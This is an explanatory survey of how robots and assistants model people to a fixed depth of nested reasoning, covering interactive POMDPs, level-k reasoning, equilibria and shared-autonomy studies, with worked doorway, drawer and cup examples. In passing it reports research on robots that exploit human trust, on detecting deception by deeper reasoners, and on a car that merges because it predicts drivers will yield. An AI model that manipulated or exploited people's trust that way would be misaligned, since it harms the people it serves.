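# Robots and assistants that model people to a fixed depth of reasoning

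## What does it mean for a robot to model a person to a fixed depth?

A robot that models a person to a fixed depth chooses its actions by predicting what the person will do. That prediction may include the person's prediction of the robot, and so on, up to a limit the designer sets. People and machines may need to predict each other wherever they share a space or a task. For example, a driver who expects an automated car to yield will pull out in front of it. The car's planner should account for that expectation, and a driver who meets such cars every day may come to rely on it doing so.

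People make such predictions using theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent and to predict its actions from them. Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, argue that machines need a computational version of it to work well with people. Second-order theory of mind concerns what one agent believes about another's beliefs. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built a small example in which a person teaches a sorting rule to a software learner by placing cards in bins. A basic learner tracks only which rules are still possible. The second-order learner also estimates what the teacher thinks it has learned. When that estimate differs from what it actually knows, it can tell the teacher that the rule seems to be about shape but that fill is still possible.

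If a robot's model of a person includes the person's view of the robot, its prediction depends on what the person thinks the robot will do. That depends on what the person thinks the robot thinks, and so on. This regress has no natural stopping point.

### Why the nesting has to stop

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) gives the basic reason for fixing the depth. Agents with infinitely nested beliefs correspond to functions that no computer can compute, so a planner can only approximate them. Finite nesting is computable but can take a lot of computation. If the planner considers M candidate models of the other agent at each of l levels, it must solve on the order of M to the power l single-agent planning problems, or about a thousand for ten candidates and three levels. Callaghan and colleagues avoid most of this computation by using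 the nested framework only to keep track of beliefs, without solving it for an optimal plan.

*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes a nested planner whose computing time grows only linearly with depth when the agents can observe everything. Computing time alone therefore does not explain why designers so often stop after one or two steps. *GOMA* (2024), a model for robot assistants that communicate with their users, caps the depth at two for another reason, which is that people rarely reason further than that.

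Game theory can avoid counting steps of reasoning by using a Nash equilibrium, in which every agent's beliefs about the others are correct and every agent's action is the best one given those beliefs. Further reasoning would not change anyone's choice. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) treats human-robot interaction as a two-player game but gives three reasons for not modelling the person as someone who solves it. The first is that the computation is intractable. The second is that when the robot and person have different aims, the game will have many equilibria, and the robot cannot tell which one the person has in mind. The third is that people do not make everyday decisions this way.

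*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that certain idealised agents, which predict their own actions along with everything else, can form consistent predictions of one another and so reach theory of mind of infinite order, with no limit on depth. The proof relies on a prior over all computable universes and a mathematical device called a reflective oracle. The result gives designers a theoretical ideal, but not a planner for a robot in a corridor.

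### The parts of a planner

Most of the planners discussed here build on the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which models planning by an agent that cannot see the full state of the world. The agent holds a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. It revises this belief after every observation and chooses actions for their expected reward now and later. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain the model with a standard toy problem. A player faces two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and produces a growl that indicates the tiger's side correctly 85 per cent of the time. With a single move left, opening a door beats listening only if the player is more than 90 per cent sure where the tiger is. One growl is not enough, but two from the same side make the player about 97 per cent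 sure.

An ordinary POMDP treats anything other agents do as noise in the environment. The interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, instead includes a model of the other agent in the hidden state.

To turn a prediction into a choice, a planner needs a decision rule. The simplest is the best response: take the action with the highest expected value, given what the other agent will probably do. People are less exact than this, and they slip more often when a slip costs little. Modellers therefore tend to use noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

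P(a) = exp(λV(a)) / Σ exp(λV(b)),

where V(a) is the value of action a and the sum runs over all available actions b. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2018), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, call λ the precision. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the choice approaches the best response.

The same formula lets a robot work backwards from actions to goals. Suppose a person is heading for one of two doors. For each door, the robot computes how probable the observed steps would be if that door were the goal, then multiplies the result by how likely that goal seemed beforehand. Steps that bend left are efficient for reaching the left door and wasteful for reaching the right one, so the left door gains probability. A Bayesian theory-of-mind planner infers a person's goals or beliefs in this way and then acts on the result. The accuracy of its inference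 depends on its assumption about how people choose. If a person heading for the right door bends left to avoid a puddle that the robot has not registered, the robot will wrongly raise the probability of the left door.

### Counting levels

An agent's depth, or level, is the number of nested models it holds. A level-0 agent does not model its partner. A level-1 agent models its partner as level 0, and a level-2 agent models its partner as level 1. Wright and Leyton-Brown count levels this way, and so do Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi. Callaghan and colleagues do the same for their zeroth-order and second-order learners.

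Other papers start counting elsewhere, so the same number can mean different things. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2018) starts at level −1, an agent that reacts only to its environment. Its level 0 agent already tries to work out what kind of partner it faces, which makes it level 1 in the count from zero. Çelikok and colleagues use the labels L1 to L4 to rank models of the user, not the reasoners. L1 is a fixed description of the user, L2 is a learned profile, L3 is a model of a user who plans around an unchanging system, and L4 is a model of a user who plans around a system that adapts. A system with an L4 model of its user models someone who models it, so it reasons at level 2 or above.

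### A doorway, worked through

To illustrate the levels, suppose a robot and a person reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and each must go or wait without seeing the other's choice. Both receive the same payoff, which is 8 if only the robot goes, 10 if only the person goes, −10 if both go and collide, and 0 if both wait. A level-0 robot or person goes with probability 0.9, whatever the other may do.

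The level-1 robot expects a level-0 person. If it goes, it expects to collide nine times out of ten, for an expected value of 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 8 = −8.2. If it waits, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so it waits. A level-1 person reasons the same way about a level-0 robot and also waits. The level-2 robot expects a level-1 person, so it predicts that the doorway will be free and goes.

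| Agent | Prediction about the partner | Value of going | Value of waiting | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 robot | goes with probability 0.9 | −8.2 | 9 | waits |
| Level-1 person | goes with probability 0.9 | −8 | 7.2 | waits |
| Level-2 robot | waits | 8 | 0 | goes |
| Level-2 person | waits | 10 | 0 | goes |
| Level-3 robot | goes | −10 | 10 | waits |

The pattern continues at every higher level, with odd-level robots waiting and even-level robots going, so more depth does not bring the robot closer to a settled answer in this game. The right choice depends on the level at which the actual person reasons.

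The level-2 robot's best choice also depends on how noisy the level-1 person's choices are. If the person chooses by noisy rationality with λ = 0.1, they wait about 82 per cent of the time, and the robot still does better by going (about 4.8, against 1.8 for waiting). With λ = 0.01, the person waits only 54 per cent of the time. Going is then worth −0.3 and waiting 4.6, so the robot waits.

### Three choices inside one cut

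Truncation means stopping the nesting at some level and putting a simple model of behaviour at the bottom. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes the usual procedure. The designer fixes a depth and assigns probabilities to the actions of the last agent in the chain. The planner then computes the best action one level up, passes it to the next level, and repeats this until it reaches the robot's own decision. The designer makes three choices in this procedure, though papers often report only the depth.

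When the number of levels is fixed, each agent in the chain assumes that it reasons more deeply than its partner, as Albrecht and Stone point out. A level-2 robot therefore cannot represent a person who is also at level 2. An additional level also does not always change behaviour. Hula and colleagues study a game in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to return. Under their assumptions, a level-1 trustee gains nothing from modelling the investor and acts just as a level-0 trustee would, so a level-2 investor behaves like a level-1 investor.

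The behaviour at level 0 is less visible but at least as important. If the level-0 agent in the doorway is timid and goes with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9, the level-1 robot now goes (6.2 against 1), the level-1 person goes too (8 against 0.8), and the level-2 robot waits. Every move in the table flips, although each agent's depth of reasoning is unchanged.

Evidence from people suggests that the bottom level deserves this attention. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, gathered 13,863 choices from ten experiments with simple two-player games. Researchers had nearly always assumed that level-0 players choose at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown replaced this assumption with simple rules of thumb, such as favouring the action with the best possible payoff, the best worst case or the fairest outcome. The change improved the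 predictions of all three level-based models they tried. With the most detailed version, the estimated share of level-0 players rose from a median of 0.37 to 0.65. Some of what had looked like deep reasoning may therefore have been shallow behaviour that the random-choice assumption described poorly. The data come from one-off games with simultaneous moves, so the figures will not carry over to a robot in a kitchen, but every higher level will still depend on the bottom one because the levels are built up from it.

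The designer must also decide what the modelled person knows about the robot. Dragan describes a model for automated driving in which the person has access to the robot's planned movements and picks the best reply to them. In the doorway example, if the robot plans to go, this person waits and both receive 8; if the robot plans to wait, the person goes and both receive 10. The robot therefore waits, whereas the level-2 robot in the table went. The two modelled people reason to the same depth, since both take the robot's behaviour as given and reply to it. The robots choose differently only because the person in Dragan's model sees the robot's plan, while the person modelled by the level-2 robot has to guess it.

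Whether a person knows the robot's aims is a separate question from whether they know its plans. *GOMA* distinguishes two cases. In one, both parties start with the same assigned task. In the other, the assistant must infer the user's goal, and the user knows that it is trying to help. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) consider a person who does not know the robot's objective, and compare the behaviour that results when the robot models that person as conservative, optimistic, rational or trusting. The trusting human learns the robot's objective by assuming that its actions straightforwardly serve it.

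### Two kinds of non-strategic human

Many planners rely on the assumption that the person will not try to influence the robot. Their designers call such a person non-strategic, but the term covers two quite different kinds of people.

A level-0 human ignores the robot and walks through a doorway as if it were empty. Albrecht and Stone report that the vast majority of methods for recognising plans from observed actions are of the "keyhole" type, which models people this way by assuming they are unaware of the observer. With this model, a robot can keep out of a person's way but has no reason to expect that its own movements will change what the person does.

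The other responds to the robot without trying to steer it. Dragan's driver, for example, takes the car's plan as fixed and does the best he or she can within it. On the scale that starts at zero, this driver is a level-1 human, and a robot that plans around the driver reasons at level 2. This makes a large practical difference because the robot can now use its own movements to influence what the person does. Dragan's car sometimes merges in front of another driver because the model predicts that the driver will slow down. A car that treats people as moving obstacles may never get to merge.

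Game theorists use "strategic" differently. Wright and Leyton-Brown call an agent strategic if it forms beliefs about others' actions and responds to them in its own interest. By that definition, the responsive driver would be strategic, and only the person who ignores the robot would be non-strategic. They also note that some authors call an agent strategic merely for considering the effects of its own actions. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "non-strategic" alone whether the modelled person in a robotics paper reacts to the robot. Neither kind of model includes a person who steps into the doorway early so that the robot will give way.

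## How does an interactive POMDP represent nested beliefs, and where does it stop?

An I-POMDP agent assigns a probability to each interactive state, which is Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's term for a combination of a world state and a model of the agent's partner. For a workshop robot, one interactive state might be that the spanner is in the left-hand drawer and the person nearby thinks it is in the right-hand one.

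### The definition

Suppose robot i shares a task with one person j. The robot's I-POMDP at level l is the tuple

I-POMDP(i, l) = ⟨IS(i, l), A, T, Ω, O, R⟩

The set A contains every pair of actions the two can take. T gives the probability of each next world state after a given pair, Ω lists what the robot may observe, O gives the probability of each observation, and R is the robot's reward. An ordinary POMDP has the same parts, except that only one agent acts. The nesting comes from IS, the set of interactive states:

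IS(i, 0) = S

IS(i, l) = S × M(j, l − 1), for l ≥ 1

S is the set of world states, and M(j, l − 1) is the set of candidate models of the person, one level below the robot. A level-2 robot therefore considers level-1 models of the person, each containing a belief about level-0 models of the robot.

A candidate model may be intentional or subintentional. An intentional model describes a person who plans based on their beliefs and preferences. It consists of the person's current belief and a "frame", which holds everything else they need to plan, such as their possible actions, senses and rewards. Only the belief changes during the interaction. A subintentional model maps what the person has seen so far to what they do next, without representing beliefs or aims. The level-0 model in the doorway example, in which the person goes with probability 0.9 whatever happens, is subintentional.

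An intentional person at level 0 still plans, by solving an ordinary POMDP in which the robot's actions are treated as noise, for instance with every action equally likely. Such a person can think carefully and far ahead about the drawers without considering what the robot wants or knows.

In this framework, actions change only the physical world, and neither agent can observe the other's model directly. So the robot can change what a person believes only by doing something the person will notice, and it has to infer the person's beliefs from the effects of their behaviour.

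### One update, with two candidate people

Suppose a robot knows that the spanner is in the left-hand drawer. A person comes to fetch it and can open one drawer. Their reward is 10 for opening the correct drawer and −10 for opening the wrong one. They have time to read a smudged label once beforehand, for a reward of −1, and the reading points to the correct drawer 80 per cent of the time. The robot considers two level-0 models of this person, with the same frame but different beliefs. In the first, the person is unsure and gives each drawer a probability of 0.5. In the second, the person is mistaken and is 90 per cent sure that the spanner is on the right. The robot gives the first model a probability of 0.6 and the second a probability of 0.4.

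The robot first solves each model to predict the person's action. The unsure person expects to gain 0 from opening a drawer at once and 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5 from reading the label first, so they read it. The mistaken person expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 from opening the right-hand drawer. They would open that drawer whatever the label said, so reading it would only reduce their expected gain by 1, and they reach for the drawer immediately.

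The robot then works out what the person would observe and updates the belief inside each model. Since the spanner is on the left, the label points the unsure person to the left with probability 0.8, which raises their belief in the left-hand drawer to 0.8. With probability 0.2 it points them to the right and their belief falls to 0.2, so the robot now has two candidate models of the unsure person instead of one. The mistaken person finds an empty drawer and becomes certain that the spanner is on the left.

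Finally, the robot weights the candidates by its own observation. Its camera correctly distinguishes reading from reaching 90 per cent of the time, and here it detects reading. The robot multiplies a candidate's probability by 0.9 if the model predicted reading and by 0.1 if it predicted reaching, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

| Candidate | Predicted action | What the person observes | New belief in left-hand drawer | Probability before camera report | Probability after camera report |
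|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | reads label | label points left | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.745 |
| Unsure | reads label | label points right | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.186 |
| Mistaken | opens right-hand drawer | empty drawer | 1 | 0.40 | 0.069 |

The robot now assigns a probability of 0.186 to the possibility that the label has misled the person and they are about to open the wrong drawer. If the robot would lose 10 from a mistake as well, its expected loss is 1.86, so it should open the left-hand drawer and show the spanner if doing so means a loss of 1. If it had updated only the probabilities of the two models and not the beliefs inside them, it would have assumed that the unsure person was still evenly split between the drawers and put the chance of a mistake at about 47 per cent.

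In general the robot may be unsure of the world state too. The new probability of world state s′ together with model θ′ is

b′(s′, θ′) ∝ Σ b(s, θ) × Pr(a_j | θ) × T(s, a_i, a_j, s′) × O_j(o_j | s′, a_i, a_j) × O_i(o_i | s′, a_i, a_j)

The sum runs over each earlier state s and model θ, and over each action a_j and observation o_j of the person's that would turn θ into θ′. Pr(a_j | θ) is the predicted probability of the person's action, O_j gives the probability of the person's observation, and O_i weights the result by the probability of the robot's observation. If the person is at level 1, the robot has to run the same update from the person's side to find how θ changes, and that update includes updating the person's level-0 model of the robot. The recursion ends at level 0 with an ordinary POMDP update.

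To choose an action, the robot adds the reward it expects now to the value of the belief it expects to hold next:

U(b) = max over a of [ ER(b, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | a, b) U(b′) ]

ER is the expected reward given the person's predicted actions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The spanner decision covered only one step, so it left out the second term.

With another level of reasoning, the model can include what the person infers from the robot's behaviour. Suppose the person misled by the label knows that the robot can see the spanner, and expects it to step in nine times out of ten before a mistake and never otherwise. If the robot does nothing, their belief that the spanner is in the left-hand drawer falls from 0.2 to about 0.02. A level-2 robot can predict this effect, but a level-1 robot cannot, because none of the candidate people it models has any expectation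 about what it will do.

### Why solving it is so expensive

In the prediction step, the robot has to solve a planning problem for each of its M candidate models of the person. Each modelled person in turn has M candidate models of the robot, so the number of problems multiplies by M at every level down. With l levels, the robot has to solve on the order of M to the power l problems, most of them at level 0.

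Any finite list of candidates is a simplification, because a belief can take any value between 0 and 1. The drawer example alone has infinitely many possible people. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) prove in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* that from level 2 upwards, a belief in its general form cannot assign a probability to every possible belief one level down. Those lower beliefs can be functions of any shape, and the number of parameters needed to describe one has no limit. The designer therefore has to restrict the candidates to a manageable family.

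Each planning problem is also hard, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step of look-ahead. In a two-player version of the tiger game, the players also hear creaks that hint at which door the other player has opened. Each player has three actions and six possible observations, so one step can go 18 ways and three steps can go 5,832 ways.

### Sampling the beliefs

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz approximate the belief with a set of samples called particles. Each particle pairs one world state with one model of the partner, whose own belief may be another set of particles. Their interactive particle filter puts every particle through the steps in the drawer example, then redraws the set so that likely particles multiply and unlikely ones tend to disappear.

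A worked example uses two particles in the tiger game. One has the tiger on the left and the other has it on the right, and in both the partner has no idea where it is. The partner will therefore listen and may hear a growl from either side, so two particles become four. The first player now hears a growl from the left and no creak, which has a probability of 0.765 if the tiger is on the left and both are listening. The particle in which the tiger is on the left and the partner also heard it there gets a weight of 0.85 × 0.765, or about 0.65. After rescaling all four weights, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, which is correct.

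With 1,000 particles, a level-1 update in this game took a third of a second, compared with 85 seconds for a method that checks a regular grid of beliefs. At level 2, the particle filter took 11 minutes 41 seconds, about 2,000 times as long as at level 1. These times come from an old desktop computer, but the total number of particles would still grow exponentially with depth on faster hardware, because the filter uses the same number at every level. The researchers' error bound covers only level 1. At deeper levels, a slight error in a nested belief can change the action the robot predicts, and that action may be the worst possible one to plan for.

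Other methods shorten the list of candidate models. A planner need not solve both of two models that lead to the same behaviour, so Doshi et al. cluster models likely to produce similar behaviour and keep a representative set. Any shortlist may leave out the model that fits the actual partner, so *Incorporating Inference into Online Planning in Multiagent Settings*, by Chen, Doshi and colleagues, revises the list using data from the interaction. In Sonu and Doshi's *Bimodal Switching for Online Planning in Multiagent Settings*, the agent plans as if it were alone while it is still very unsure about the world, because it can learn little about the other agent from its observations at that stage. It switches to modelling the other agent later.

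### Giving the partner perfect sight

Hoang and Low's *Interactive POMDP Lite* introduces I-POMDP Lite, which simplifies the model of the partner instead. The robot may be unsure of the world state, but it models a partner who observes that state fully and assumes the robot does too. With no nested beliefs to track, the planner can prepare a table of actions for each level in advance and reuse it, so computation grows only linearly with depth. A level-0 agent responds to a partner who acts at random. An agent at any higher level responds to a mixture of all the levels below it, weighted equally unless the designer has reason to choose other weights.

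I-POMDP Lite outperformed a standard approximate I-POMDP planner in a ten-state game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Against an opponent who could see the true state, I-POMDP Lite scored 24.7, while the standard planner, which assumed an opponent with limited sight, scored −37.9. When the opponent did have limited sight, I-POMDP Lite still scored higher (17.4 against 13.3). It could plan ten steps ahead in 24 seconds, whereas the standard planner needed 177 seconds for two steps and ran out of memory at three.

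Hoang and Low also simulated an automated car and a human-driven car at a junction. Across 800 runs, planners at levels 1 and 2 had a lower combined penalty for delays and accidents than a level-0 planner. A script controlled the human-driven car and mostly avoided moves likely to cause a crash, so the result is weak evidence about real drivers.

Assuming perfect sight may be reasonable at an open junction, but it fails in the drawer example. A person who sees everything goes straight to the left-hand drawer, so I-POMDP Lite would never predict the mistake that the robot is there to prevent. Hoang and Low prove that the loss from wrong predictions is at most proportional to the error in the predicted action probabilities, but that error can be large when the person is mistaken.

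### Searching only the futures that matter

Monte Carlo tree search deals with the growth in possible futures by simulating many of them from the agent's present belief and concentrating on the actions that look promising, so the agent doesn't have to plan for every belief it might hold. Each simulation draws one candidate state from that belief and treats it as the true one throughout. Hula and colleagues adapted this search to the investor and trustee game, which lasts ten rounds. Earlier I-POMDP studies of the game had looked only two rounds ahead.

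Schwartz (2023), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems*, describes an interactive POMDP planner that uses a separate search tree for each level of reasoning. It does not require the partner to observe the world perfectly. In experiments, it found substantially better plans than I-POMDP Lite, was in the best case more than 50 times faster, and handled a problem with over 88,000 states. These results weaken the case for stopping at a shallow level only to save computation. However, the planner assumes that the partner reasons at one specific level, and a robot that has just met someone cannot know which.

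### Letting a network propose the candidates

Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, train a neural network to suggest which candidates are worth checking. In one test, a simulated agent called Alice wants to put two particular blocks, out of ten on a grid, next to each other. Another agent, Bob, wants either to help or to hinder her, but does not know which blocks she wants. An observer trying to work out Bob's intention must therefore consider what Bob thinks Alice is doing. There are 45 possible pairs of blocks and two possible intentions, which makes 90 combinations.

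With the network's suggestions, the observer checked only six combinations and came close to the accuracy of checking all 90. The network on its own identified Alice's goal about 17 per cent of the time. Its suggestions were still useful because the observer tested each one by working out what Alice and Bob would do if it were true and comparing that with what they did.

In a second test, drivers at a junction could not see every car. Nine candidates were nearly as accurate as 72. A comparison network that predicted actions directly, with no explicit nested beliefs, never correctly predicted when a driver would honk to warn another. Jha and colleagues generated the agents in both tests with nested planners like the ones the observer used to interpret them. The tests therefore show that the network speeds up inference, but not that the candidates resemble people.

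A neural network can also replace more of the framework. In IPOMDP-net, the network's hidden state replaces the whole nested belief. Other designers train a neural policy for each level of reasoning against the level below. These systems act quickly, but Jha and colleagues point out that IPOMDP-net cannot infer a partner's goals from their actions.

### Tracking beliefs without planning

A robot can also maintain nested beliefs without searching for an optimal plan, as the card-sorting learner of Callaghan and colleagues does. *BeliefNest* (2025) describes a simulator that applies a similar idea to agents controlled by language models in the game Minecraft. The simulator represents nested beliefs as a hierarchy of simulated worlds. One world might represent what an agent believes, and another what that agent thinks a second agent believes. The simulator can build a prompt for the language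 model from any of these worlds.

A robot that only tracks beliefs needs a separate rule for acting on them. In the drawer example, it could show the spanner whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in ten, since stepping in is a tenth as bad as a mistake. But a robot following that rule looks only one step ahead, so it would not take into account that people may stop reading labels if it always steps in.

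### What a finite hierarchy leaves out

A level-2 robot cannot represent a level-2 person. A level-2 person models a level-1 robot, so adding a model of that person would by definition make the robot level 3, and it would then lack a model of level-3 people. To represent a partner at its own level, the robot would in effect have to contain a model of itself. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, trace this limit to the paradox of self-reference and note that all recursive models of this kind share it. They count levels from −1, so their level 0 is level 1 here.

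The belief update cannot reveal that the right model is missing, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the candidate models on the list. A model that is not on the list has a probability of zero, and no observation can raise that. The robot may become very confident in whichever wrong candidate fits best. Alon and colleagues therefore add a separate check that compares the partner's behaviour with what the agent's models predict. If the mismatch is too large, the agent stops relying on its models and switches to a defensive policy, such as quitting the game. They designed the check to catch deception by deeper reasoners, and a robot using it can notice that its models are wrong without having a better one.

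A missing level is not always harmful. In the doorway game, level-0 and level-2 people both go, so a level-1 robot that mistakes a level-2 person for a level-0 one is still right to wait.

A model with finite nesting also cannot represent common knowledge, where both parties know something, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Suppose a robot and a person are facing each other and a lamp between them turns green. A level-1 robot can represent that the person knows the lamp is green. A level-2 robot can also represent that the person knows the robot knows. Each further level adds one step to this chain, so no finite level completes it.

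### How equilibrium compares

A Nash equilibrium has no levels to choose, but it depends on common knowledge, as Alon and colleagues note. Nor does it tell the robot in the doorway what to do. That game has three equilibria:

- The robot goes and the person waits, and both receive 8.
- The person goes and the robot waits, and both receive 10.
- Both choose at random, with the robot going about 36 per cent of the time and the person about 29 per cent. They collide roughly one time in ten, and each receives 2.9 on average.

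The second equilibrium is best for both, but the definition of equilibrium does not imply that people will settle on it. If a robot waits for a person who is following the first equilibrium, neither will move.

Hula and colleagues share Dragan's objection that people often depart from equilibrium play. Hoang and Low further object that an equilibrium specifies the best actions only at that equilibrium, so it gives the robot little help with a person who departs from it. It also assumes that agents will not deviate together when that would benefit them, which people often do. The computation is also hard. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz note that finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete even for a team whose members share a single reward but see different things, so no method can solve the problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

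An I-POMDP lets the robot plan a response to any mixture of people it can represent, whether or not they are playing an equilibrium. But the designer has to choose the depth of reasoning and the bottom level beforehand.

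## Which models of the human do robots and assistants use?

Most designers of robots and assistants set both the depth of reasoning and the bottom level by adopting one of a few standard models of the person. These models differ mainly in what the modelled person considers about the robot.

| Modelled person | What the person's choice depends on | Person's level | Robot's level |
|---|---|---|---|
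| Ignores the robot | the state of the world and their own goal | 0 | 1 |
| Perfect collaborator | the best joint plan for both | none | none |
| Myopic collaborator | the robot's present action and the immediate reward | 1 | 2 |
| Best-responding human | the robot's whole plan and their own reward | 1 | 2 |
| Goal-inferring observer | what the robot's movements suggest about its goal | 1 | 2 |

In the formulas below, x is the state of the world and g is the person's goal. The person's and the robot's actions are u_H and u_R, and their total rewards over the planning period are R_H and R_R.

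### The person ignores the robot

The simplest model gives the probability of each action as

P(u_H | x, g)

One model of the human leaves out the robot's plans and beliefs. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) used this model in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* for assistants that help with a hidden goal, such as finding a folder on a computer. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does, but not which folder the user wants. It infers the folder from the user's clicks and offers shortcuts.

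Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best assistance is PSPACE-complete even in this restricted problem, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Their proof relies on an unusual user whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. They also study an easier version, in which the user accepts any helpful action and an unhelpful one does no harm. A simple short-sighted rule then does nearly as well as an assistant that knows the goal. If all goals are equally likely, the rule's expected loss is at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of goals, so doubling the number of folders raises that limit by only a constant amount.

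Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, applied the same kind of model to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick while the robot adds movements of its own. Earlier systems typically predicted the person's goal first and helped only once they were confident. Hindsight optimisation instead gives each robot action an expected cost over all the possible goals and picks the cheapest:

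Q(b, u_H, u_R) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, u_H, u_R)

Here b(g) is the probability that the goal is g, and Q_g is the cost of finishing the task if the goal is g and the robot knows this from the next step on.

Suppose a robot arm faces two cups. Turning towards the left-hand cup leaves 5 seconds of work if the person wants that cup and 9 seconds if they want the other. Moving straight ahead leaves 6 seconds either way. If the probability that the person wants the left-hand cup is 0.6, turning leaves an expected 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6 seconds of work, so the robot moves straight ahead. It turns once the probability rises above 0.75. The robot can therefore help while it is still uncertain which cup the person wants.

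A robot with this model has no reason to signal its intentions. The modelled person's next action depends only on the world and their own goal, so showing them which cup the arm is heading for would not change the prediction. The robot can change the predicted action only by changing the physical situation, for instance by moving its hand closer to a cup.

Hindsight optimisation also gives the robot no reason to ask questions. It calculates every cost as if the robot will know the goal at the next step anyway, so a two-second question is worth no more than a two-second pause. In the example, both have an expected cost of 2 + 5 = 7 seconds. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, accept this limitation because a person with a joystick constantly supplies information, and because people get frustrated when a machine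 keeps asking them questions. They note that Macindoe and colleagues used a similar user model in 2012 for computer-controlled sidekicks in cooperative games, but planned the sidekick's actions with a POMDP. A full POMDP planner can value a question because it accounts for how the answer would change its later actions.

Javdani and colleagues' robot updates its estimate of the person's goal from the joystick input only, so that it does not mistake its own behaviour for the person's. If the arm drifted towards the left-hand cup because the robot was helping, and the robot treated that movement as evidence, it would become more confident in its existing estimate.

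In a feeding task, 23 participants lined up a fork with one of three bites of food. They succeeded more often and finished faster with hindsight optimisation than with a predict-then-act method or the joystick alone. The predict-then-act robot helped only 31 per cent of the time, and it took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence level required to start. Participants preferred hindsight optimisation to the predict-then-act method, but felt less in control with it.

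In an easier grasping task, ten participants were again faster and used the joystick less with the new method, but they tended to prefer the predict-then-act method, though the difference was not statistically significant. One participant complained of "feeling it has a mind of its own". In a third study, 28 participants tied ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped them. With the new method they spent less time idle and less time with their hands too close to the robot's, but the results for total completion time were mixed.

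Some participants did not behave as the model assumed. In the grasping task, some noticed what the robot was doing and adapted to it, letting the arm travel towards all the objects and touching the joystick only to steer it to the right one. The method still worked because an idle joystick left its estimate of the goal unchanged. It worked less well when the camera gave a slightly wrong position for a bite of food, because the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it.

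Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, used the same approximation in a game with doors, keys and gems. They compared it with an assistant that picks one goal at random, weighted by the inferred probabilities, and pursues it. Averaging over goals was safer when the quickest route to one likely goal would have made another unreachable. But in the one problem where the inferred probabilities were wrong, averaging failed, while the random method sometimes helped by luck.

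There is also a limit to what a robot can learn from someone it believes is ignoring it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, illustrate this with a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At a certain point, shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B can take it at the side or on top. A person who is building A will always choose the side, and one who is building B will choose it half the time. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for A and the person places a block at the side, the probability rises to

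0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still assigns B a higher probability than A, so it completes B. A block on top would only have raised B's probability. A person who wants A therefore has no move that prevents the mistake, even if the robot models people as choosing more accurately. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third.

### The person is a perfect collaborator

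A robot can instead assume that the person shares its reward and will carry out their part of the best joint plan:

(u_R*, u_H*) = the pair of plans that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H)

Dragan points out that the robot is in effect planning for one body with extra limbs. Neither party has to predict the other, so there are no nested predictions to cut off. But people don't know the plan, and they often depart from it at the first step. Dragan's remedy is to have the robot compute a new joint plan from wherever the person's action has left them.

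Dragan and colleagues tested this online with 234 participants. In the game, based on the travelling-salesman problem, each participant and a simulated robot divided up a set of targets and tried to visit them all as quickly as possible. One version of the robot kept to its original plan, and another replanned each time the person reached a target. Teams finished significantly faster with the replanning robot, and participants preferred it, especially early on. A third version did better still by inferring the person's next target from their movements and replanning before they got there.

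Replanning suited the game because each move changed the situation and the robot could work around the change. It works less well at the doorway from the earlier example, where the best joint plan is for the person to go and the robot to wait. If the person waits too, the situation stays the same, so replanning produces the same plan and the robot keeps waiting.

### The person is a myopic collaborator

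People may share the robot's aim but look only one step ahead. A robot can model this by assuming that the person picks the action with the best immediate reward, r, given what the robot is doing now:

u_H*(u_R) = the action that maximises r(x, u_R, u_H)

The robot then chooses its own actions so that the person's short-sighted response turns out well over the whole task. Dragan describes a study of handovers in which people took an object from a robot and put it down somewhere else. People tend to take a mug in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist their arm or change their grip to put it on a shelf.

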